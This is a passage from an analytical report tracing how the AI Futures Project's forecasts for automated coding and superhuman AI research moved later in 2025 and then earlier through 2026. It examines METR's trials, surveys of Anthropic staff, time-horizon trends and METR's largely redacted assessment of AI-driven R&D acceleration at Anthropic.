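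Survey estimates are much larger. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the gap between what participants in the earlier trial believed and what the trial measured. The survey asked about value, not speed, so it does not directly contradict the trials.

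The original trial contributed to Lifland's July revision, but he did not say how much of the two-year shift was due to it. The December breakdown does not list the trial as a separate cause. The second trial's results pointed towards more uplift, but they came out in February 2026, too late to affect the 2025 revisions.

### How newspapers reported the change

Most of the coverage appeared after the December model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, also a Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom. TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

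The AI Futures Project responded on its blog on 27 January 2026. It objected to the confusion between mode and median, and to the implication in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that the group had been confident about 2027. It also objected that several newspapers had presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site correctly attributed the settings to Lifland.

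The correction was justified, but the group had made the mistake easy to make. It acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its December announcement had also described a shift of three to five years "in our median for full coding automation", which sounds like a change in the authors' beliefs. The figure came from the model, and Lifland's personal median for coding had moved much less because he had never fully believed the model's earlier output.

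The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later but were wrong about how far, and readers could easily have concluded that a confident prediction had failed. The group changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also contacted the publications, but only one replied, denying that it had made a mistake.

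### What kind of revision was it?

The table classifies the main steps by the reasons that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for them.

| Change in AGI median | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2031 to 2033 (July) | Model corrections and METR's trial | New formula and new measurement |
| Kokotajlo, 2028 to end of 2029 (August) | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis he broadly agreed with | Mostly deference |
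| Lifland, 2033 to 2035 (November) | Early results from the new model | New formula |
| Kokotajlo, end of 2029 to 2030 (November) | Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 | General impression of new evidence |

Larsen's reasons are harder to classify because the joint statement gives only a general explanation for all three authors. A change in the milestone being forecast cannot explain the delay, because switching from the superhuman coder to the less demanding AC would by itself have moved the coding date earlier, and the joint statement uses the same milestone for both sets of medians. The passage of time explains almost none of the delay either, since none of the three had given AGI much chance of arriving in 2025.

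Lifland's revision was therefore mostly a correction of his own reasoning. Kokotajlo gave more weight to events and other people's judgement, although by December he too was mostly relying on the new model. Someone who had never relied on the old model had much less reason to push their forecast later. The project attributed about seven months of delay to slower growth in time horizons, and the METR trial gave reason to doubt reports of large speedups, but together they hardly justified a delay of several years.

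Kokotajlo did not expect the new dates to last. In the December announcement, he wrote that he had private information pointing towards somewhat shorter timelines and planned to revisit his forecast within about three months.

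## Why the medians moved earlier in April and August 2026

Kokotajlo had predicted in December 2025 that his next revision would be towards shorter timelines, and it was. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for an Automated Coder (AC) about a year and a half earlier, and in August it moved them roughly another half-year earlier. Brendan Halstead, who coauthored the August update, published a forecast for the first time.

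| Forecaster | AC median, December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | None | None | January 2029 |

The table uses the April update's figure for Lifland's earlier median. The December announcement gave mid-2032, so his April shift may have been closer to two years. In April, both men also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

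### April: a faster time-horizon trend

In AI Futures Project's December announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends, especially time horizons, kept up their pace or accelerated. An unchanged pace would be enough because he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. Horizons had been growing faster since 2024, and he suspected this was because AI companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. He doubted they could keep expanding it so quickly.

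METR measured three new models in February: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their horizons continued the fast trend, according to AI Futures Project's April update. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's models, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. These results met Kokotajlo's condition, although a few months of fast growth cannot rule out a slowdown over two years.

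The authors also cut their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Much of this cut came from a new set of tests. On 29 January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The 50% horizon had doubled every 165 days (about 5.4 months) since 2023 on the old suite, and every 131 days (4.3 months) on the new one. These figures are close to the authors' estimates before and after the revision.

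METR calculated both doubling times from models it had already tested by December, so the trend would have steepened without any new releases. The new task suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but considers the new suite better overall. If it is better, the authors were right to adopt the new trend. But much of the cut in doubling time came from correcting their picture of earlier years, so it was not evidence that AI progress had sped up since December. The new trend is also imprecise at long time horizons, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

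### April: the shorter requirement

Kokotajlo made one change that Lifland did not, cutting the 80% time horizon he required for an AC from three years to one.

In a simple extrapolation, the faster doubling time brings the forecast forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by another six. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour (a round number for illustration). Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate of 5.5 months each and 50 months at four months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes 1.6 doublings and reduces the time to 44 months. Both reductions would be smaller on the superexponential trend that Kokotajlo prefers.

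Lifland's median moved about as far without the lower requirement. His December forecast was for a later date, so a faster trend could bring it forward by more years, but his revision confirms that the trend alone could produce a shift of this size.

Kokotajlo had not said in advance what would lead to the cut. His December list of evidence to look for included benchmark trends, coding uplift and revenue, but nothing that would change the requirement. He did say that he was very unsure of the requirement, and asked whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether an AC would need a horizon of 100 years.

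The April update may also count Opus 4.6 twice, since the model's measured horizon had already supported a faster trend. The cut is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon suggested, because an AC would then need a shorter horizon than he had thought. If he was impressed mainly because the model could complete long tasks, the trend already included that evidence. The update gives only "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as the reason, so readers cannot tell which he meant.

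### April: revenue and company researchers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was now above $10 billion.

That was well above the fourfold growth in Kokotajlo's revenue test, but it could not yet settle the test because the year was only a quarter over and Anthropic is one company. The figures are more relevant to coding automation than most revenue figures, since companies pay for Claude Code specifically to write software.

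The authors also deferred slightly to optimistic researchers at AI companies, while noting that many others expected automated research later. They had not said in December that these opinions would change their forecasts.

Part of Kokotajlo's revision may rest on the private information he mentioned in December, which outsiders cannot check. The April update refers to private discussions with company researchers but does not say whether the information came from them or how much they changed his forecast.

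The April revision was mostly a response to measurements, and its main cause was the one Kokotajlo had named. The lower requirement was a parameter change based on a general impression. The model's structure did not change, so new formulas cannot explain this revision, unlike the December delay.

### August: why time horizons were no longer enough

By August, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) had reported in February that even its expanded suite was nearly saturated. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from other benchmarks that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, had a 50% horizon of about 87 hours. Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR might give up measuring horizons by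 2027.

The larger problem, which better tests would not have solved, was that nobody knew what horizon an AC needs. Kokotajlo's extremes of one month and 100 years are about ten doublings apart, or about 41 months if each doubling takes four months.

The shape of the trend mattered even more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing a single parameter could move the AI Futures Model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter precisely, and that even rough estimates of uplift could give a narrower range of dates.

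The AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways of estimating how capable an AC must be, one based on uplift and one on revenue. It kept the time-horizon method, and each author chose the weights for combining the three, with uplift receiving the most.

Kokotajlo had signalled this change in December, when he called uplift a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data" and said he would redo his estimates once a reliable trend existed. He wanted a high-quality study every six months over several years. In August he had two surveys of Anthropic's staff, a METR trial with wide error bars and other researchers' estimates. He made the switch he had planned, but with data well short of the standard he had set.

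### The three-parameter uplift model

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the excess of coding uplift over 1 grows exponentially. It needs the present uplift *U*, the uplift at which an AC arrives *A*, and the time *d* that the excess takes to double. The remaining wait is:

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, an AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using the same start date.

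| Input | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| AC at an uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

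A 60% longer doubling time means a 60% longer wait. Errors in the other two inputs matter less because the formula takes their logarithm, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. If the present excess is half as large as Kokotajlo thinks, the AC arrives one doubling time, or five months, later. Varying the uplift an AC needs from 10 to 40 changes the date by less than 11 months.

Kokotajlo's final median of November 2027 was six months earlier than the simple model's date. In the full model, the excess doubles faster as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI's help with research also changes how fast capabilities grow. His median also reflects the other two methods and his one-month adjustment for the pace of AI 2027.

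### How good were the inputs?

The doubling time matters most, and the estimate of it came mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The excess over 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or a doubling time of about two months.

Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so Lifland and colleagues calculated when a model that good would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed on trend. Using that date lengthened the period from seven months to about twelve and a half, and the doubling time to 3.5 months. The rest of Kokotajlo's five-month shift came from deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

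The two surveys are hard to compare. The 1.25 is a median from a small group that Anthropic chose from its heaviest users of Claude Code. The 4 is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very large answers, and METR notes that it came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Some of the apparent growth could come from asking different people and summarizing their answers differently.

AI Futures Project conceded that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time unless the bias was growing significantly. That is right if staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor. But the bias could easily have grown. With AI, people do tasks that were not worth the time before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor project. Someone who reports how long last month's tasks would have taken without AI will count the full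 time saved on the dashboard, even though it added little value. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer this way. As agents improve, people do more such tasks, so the exaggeration grows.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers is consistent with this explanation. The median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two measures of value. It could inspect the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

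The survey's value multiplier rose from 1.3 to 2 in the year to March 2026, so its excess over 1 doubled about every seven months. With that doubling time and the other inputs unchanged, the three-parameter model gives January 2029 for an AC. The workers surveyed expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. They were not a representative sample, most do not work at a leading AI company, and they gave the 2025 figure from memory. Still, their answers make a doubling time of five months look optimistic.

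It is also unclear what Anthropic's fourfold figure measures. The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports the figure without the wording of the question. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguished several possible meanings. The figure could mean that AI helps as much as making every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is a much smaller gain. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

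Greenblatt's best guess for the most demanding meaning was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If he came to believe the figure was 4, his median for an AC would move from about four years away to 1.3 years away. He called the question an unusually tractable crux, meaning that better data could change minds on both sides.

His estimate also shows how much a growing bias could matter. If the 1.25 for Sonnet 4.5 was accurate but the true figure for Mythos Preview was 1.75, the excess would have tripled over the same twelve and a half months instead of growing twelvefold. Its doubling time would then be about eight months, which would move the AC date to June 2029.

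Anthropic was cautious about the survey. It estimated that Mythos Preview made overall progress less than twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions, and found that each contribution was real but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought.

Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for present uplift is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a reasonable compromise between the fourfold average and the much lower results of METR's developer trial.

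A reader of the August update questioned the last input, the uplift at which an AC arrives, because AI can speed people up without being able to replace them. If AI did 95% of coding almost instantly but only people could do the other 5%, coding would run 20 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.05), which is Kokotajlo's threshold. But a company that dismissed its engineers could not finish any project, so it would rather give up the AI than the engineers, and by definition it would not have an AC.

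The AI Futures Model avoids this outcome by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, whereas Kwa's model assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of research. The uplift method is therefore reliable only if the last few per cent of tasks are not much harder than the rest. In mid-2026, Anthropic still judged its newer Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

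### The revenue method

The December announcement had included a simple revenue forecast. Leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and if that revenue kept growing about 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo treated this as weak evidence about when AGI would arrive.

The more careful August method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an AC, and calculated when its models would reach the corresponding score.

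Because the forecast is based on capabilities, it can account for slower data-centre growth or for AI speeding up research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and research. The authors allowed for this by choosing a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year rather than the recent tenfold.

That choice makes a noticeable difference. If the leading company earned $50 billion and would earn $1 trillion when it had an AC (both numbers are invented), its revenue would have to grow 20-fold, which would take about 16 months at tenfold growth a year and 22 months at fivefold. The revenue threshold is even less certain, because a company could have an AC before customers had paid much for it, or earn huge sums from chatbots and advertising without one.

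### Do three matching methods confirm each other?

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him "basically the same answer, independently". He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The agreement between the three methods is some reason to trust their dates, because they could have disagreed by many years. But the methods are less independent than three separate teams would be. Each one only estimates how capable an AC must be, and the AI Futures Model then uses the same projection of computing power and research progress to calculate when AI will reach that level. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early, even if they agree.

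The lines of evidence also overlap, because Anthropic's success in 2026 raised three of them. Opus 4.6 raised the time-horizon trend, the company's staff surveys raised the uplift estimates, and its sales raised the revenue trend.

The same people also chose all the parameters, including several that could not be determined by measurement. Kokotajlo had already published a median and knew roughly what dates he found plausible. The authors acknowledged in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

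The 26-month gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians is a better guide to the uncertainty, because they used the same three methods and largely the same evidence. Some of the gap comes from the time Lifland adds outside the model for unknown mistakes and data shortages, but the methods do not determine the date by themselves. A stronger test would have different people choose the thresholds for each method without seeing one another's answers.

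Kwa's model is only a partial outside check, because Kwa built it from the AI Futures Model and took many of its inputs from other forecasters. It has eight parameters instead of 33, does not use time horizons, and gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. This later date does not contradict the August forecasts, because the milestone is more demanding than an AC and Kwa chose conservative assumptions.

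### A change in what the authors were forecasting

The August forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible development. The authors' earlier documents had implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they admitted that they had not thought much about this and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdowns.

This makes the April and August medians hard to compare. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a government slowdown that would delay an AC for many years, the overall median is the date by which the AC would be 62.5% likely without a slowdown (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Kokotajlo's August forecast reaches 50% in November 2027 and 90% in April 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the forecast reaches 62.5% about nine months after its median. If more of the probability falls early, the gap is smaller.

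His median moved only about seven months between April and August. The clarification could explain much or all of that change, but only if he had been allowing for a slowdown in April. The update does not state which authors had allowed for one.

The August 2026 forecast is easier to compare with the one from April 2025, because their assumptions are similar. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly assumed no slowdown by governments or companies, no large catastrophe and no major disruption to supply chains. The forecasts in between are ambiguous about such assumptions. The milestones still differ, because the 2025 forecast was for the superhuman coder, which is more demanding than the 2026 milestone.

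The new assumption also affects how people can score the forecast. If a government limits AI development and no AC appears, that will not show the median was wrong. To score the forecast fairly, people will have to judge what companies could have built without the limits.

The August revision therefore came mainly from changes in method, and new measurements mattered less than in April. The uplift and revenue methods changed the model's formulas, Kokotajlo based his choice of a five-month doubling time on both survey data and deference, and the authors clarified the question at the same time. They described their timelines as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's expected wait for an AC had fallen from a little over two years to 15 months. The authors explained only one month of his shift, which they attributed to his adjustment for the pace of AI 2027.

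## The November 2026 revision to 2027

The next revision came within three months and was much larger. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the earliest in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier. Lifland's moved at least two years earlier, because his August median for an Automated Coder (AC) was January 2030 and a SAR is by definition also an AC.

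The authors were responding above all to a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier.

### What METR measured

METR worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models but did not ask to try them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR learned when each model became available to most of the staff.

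Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it, if the public ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

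METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, because nobody can directly measure how many points harder one task is than another. Changing such assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

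Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They based this partly on internal evidence that METR could not publish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR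 also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

AI's contribution to the acceleration is the increase over the old rate, 0.9, multiplied by AI's share of that increase, 0.8. AI alone would therefore make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7.

An acceleration of 1.7 requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better software and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software comes from labour and experiments. If the two are about equally important and experiment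 compute doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup.

Cotra's software range implies that software supplies between half and two-thirds of progress. With those shares, a 1.7-fold overall acceleration means software improves 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast (1 + 0.7 ÷ ⅔, and 1 + 0.7 ÷ ½). Squaring these figures gives a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6.

The uplift must then keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's staff would now need an uplift of about 10 to double progress, though substantially more or less is plausible. She notes that this is close to the staff's average answer of about 12. That answer came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

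### Why the result surprised the forecasters

None of the group's August forecasts had put the chance of an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 or more by November above 4%. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These low expectations follow from the uplift Kokotajlo assumed in August. Under Cotra's simple model, an uplift of 2 speeds up software progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3.

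Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a card for one of its Haiku models. Both cards appeared after the August forecast, so they cannot show that the group was careless in August, but the group should have revised its forecast in response to them before November.

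An earlier warning came in July from METR's Thomas Kwa, who started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Using a formula of Greenblatt's for combining labour and computing power, Kwa estimated that research would run 1.77 times as fast.

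That figure is almost the same as 1.7, but it measures research and leaves out the growth of training compute. With Cotra's shares, it corresponds to overall progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa also warned that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that hardly anyone needs. Other METR staff disagreed with his conclusions. In August, his note was a reason to give high accelerations a probability of more than a few per cent, but not to expect 1.7.

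### Five months ahead of AI 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario therefore reaches this level around March or April 2027, about when its superhuman coder arrives.

The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is the speedup in software research, so it can't be compared directly with 1.7, which is the speedup in all AI progress. A speedup of 1.7 in all AI progress corresponds to 2.05 to 2.4 in software research, so Anthropic was already past the level that the scenario implies for the end of the year.

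In the AI Futures Project's February grading, AI's contribution to research had been the furthest behind of all the scenario's predictions, at 17%, and it was still far behind in August. Some of the turnaround may be real growth. For one of their November calculations, the authors assumed that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. If that multiplier rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the amount above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months.

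The rest comes from a change in how uplift was measured. The earlier scores relied on guesses about how much AI helped people with their work. The November method starts with how quickly a company's models are improving and works backwards to AI's share of that improvement. February's uplift might have scored higher under this method, so the jump from last place to five months ahead exaggerates how much changed at Anthropic between August and November.

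### New dates for SAR

The authors estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways. The table gives the main results.

| Method | What it extrapolates | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | AI's research judgement, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
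| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | An explosion driven by software alone, if one happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

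The authors filtered the AI Futures Model by keeping its structure and input ranges but discarding every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. A forecaster who learned for certain that the acceleration is 1.7 should make the same calculation. But Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of an acceleration that high at less than 4%, so the February date comes from a small and unusual minority of simulations.

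In the median case, those simulations also have AI matching the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic and METR reported. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement, and METR found in October that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. The simulations may get the overall acceleration right only because they overestimate research taste and underestimate the help from coding. If so, they would put SAR too early, because a SAR differs from an AC in its research taste.

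The filtered date moved later when the authors also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May. In simulations chosen only for their November value, AI's effect had typically grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. This shows how much the date depends on the path to 1.7, and METR published little about that path.

The research taste method avoids some of these problems because it assumes that progress continues at the recent pace and that automation does not speed it up further. It still gives 2027, so the authors considered the faster recent trend a big update even without an intelligence explosion. But the method needs a starting value for AI's research taste, and the authors used the filtered simulations to judge which values were plausible.

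The extrapolation per index point assumes a pattern that the authors inferred from how much AI's effect on research had grown: each recent point on the index must have multiplied uplift by more than earlier points did. If that multiplier keeps rising in a straight line, and the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI instead had no meaningful effect a year earlier, all of the growth took place within twelve months, and the same extrapolation gives July 2027.

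The latest date comes from the staff's own reports. The authors thought that a plain exponential might be too conservative because it leaves out further automation, but that the reports might be too optimistic. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

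The methods agree fairly well, but all of them except Davidson's start from data about Anthropic, and some use METR's figure directly. If METR has overestimated AI's role, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The authors concluded from these results that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028, and called for the whole industry to pause or substantially slow development. They had published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

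### What the August model got wrong

Lifland and colleagues examined their model's parameters and structure to find out why it had failed. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

The simplest explanation is that Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift was too low. Under Cotra's model, an acceleration of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of at least 4, twice the coding uplift he had assumed. If so, his compromise between Anthropic's survey and METR's developer trial gave too much weight to the trial, which measured open-source developers using public tools rather than Anthropic's researchers using internal ones.

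The error could also come from the December 2025 rebuild, which lowered the estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. METR's findings give no reason to undo the rebuild's corrected formulas. But its more pessimistic assumption about how AI's help grows looks doubtful if AI already accounts for an acceleration of 1.7 while people still do the most important work.

The model may also have been roughly right, with AI's true contribution smaller than 1.7. The model assigned the observed value a probability of less than 4%, which is a reason to doubt both the model and the observation.

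### How much weight the assessment can bear

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

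After a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted material. She conceded that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to request a confidential copy by 11 December. That copy would let the committee check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but other forecasters would still have to rely on someone else's account.

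METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, so outsiders can examine the 1.9, but the redactions hide most of its reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Cotra notes. METR called the 80% figure a substantially uncertain guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes another cause for the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Anthropic may have had more for experiments. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with them on reflection. His explanation requires computing power for experiments to have grown faster than it did before October 2025, since steady growth was already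 part of the old rate of progress. If it did, some of the acceleration came from hardware, and that part may stop when the hardware stops growing.

A planned examination of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities might have helped here, because a shift towards capabilities would speed up progress without any help from AI. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew the examination before METR had reached any conclusion.

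The next table shows how much the result depends on the two inputs.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (high end of what would not surprise METR) | 80% | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 (low end of what would not surprise METR) | 80% | 1.2 |

If the value were 1.2 or 1.3, the August forecasts would have needed little or no revision, because Kokotajlo's inputs implied roughly that value. Values well above 1.7 are also possible, and would suggest that even 2027 is too late a forecast.

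The figure of 1.4 comes from fitting the trend to every developer's models instead of Anthropic's alone. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Brinsa adds that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which also inflates the ratio. But a forecast of the first SAR depends on the fastest company, not the average one, so real acceleration at one company would be enough to justify an earlier date.

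Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result, since investors may well value a company more if they think its research is speeding up. According to Cotra, in the week of METR's report Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The more lasting problem is that METR needs companies' permission for studies like this one, and it admitted that it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

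Anthropic's public statements do not suggest that it used METR to exaggerate, since METR corrected them upwards. In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was only just below 2, and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

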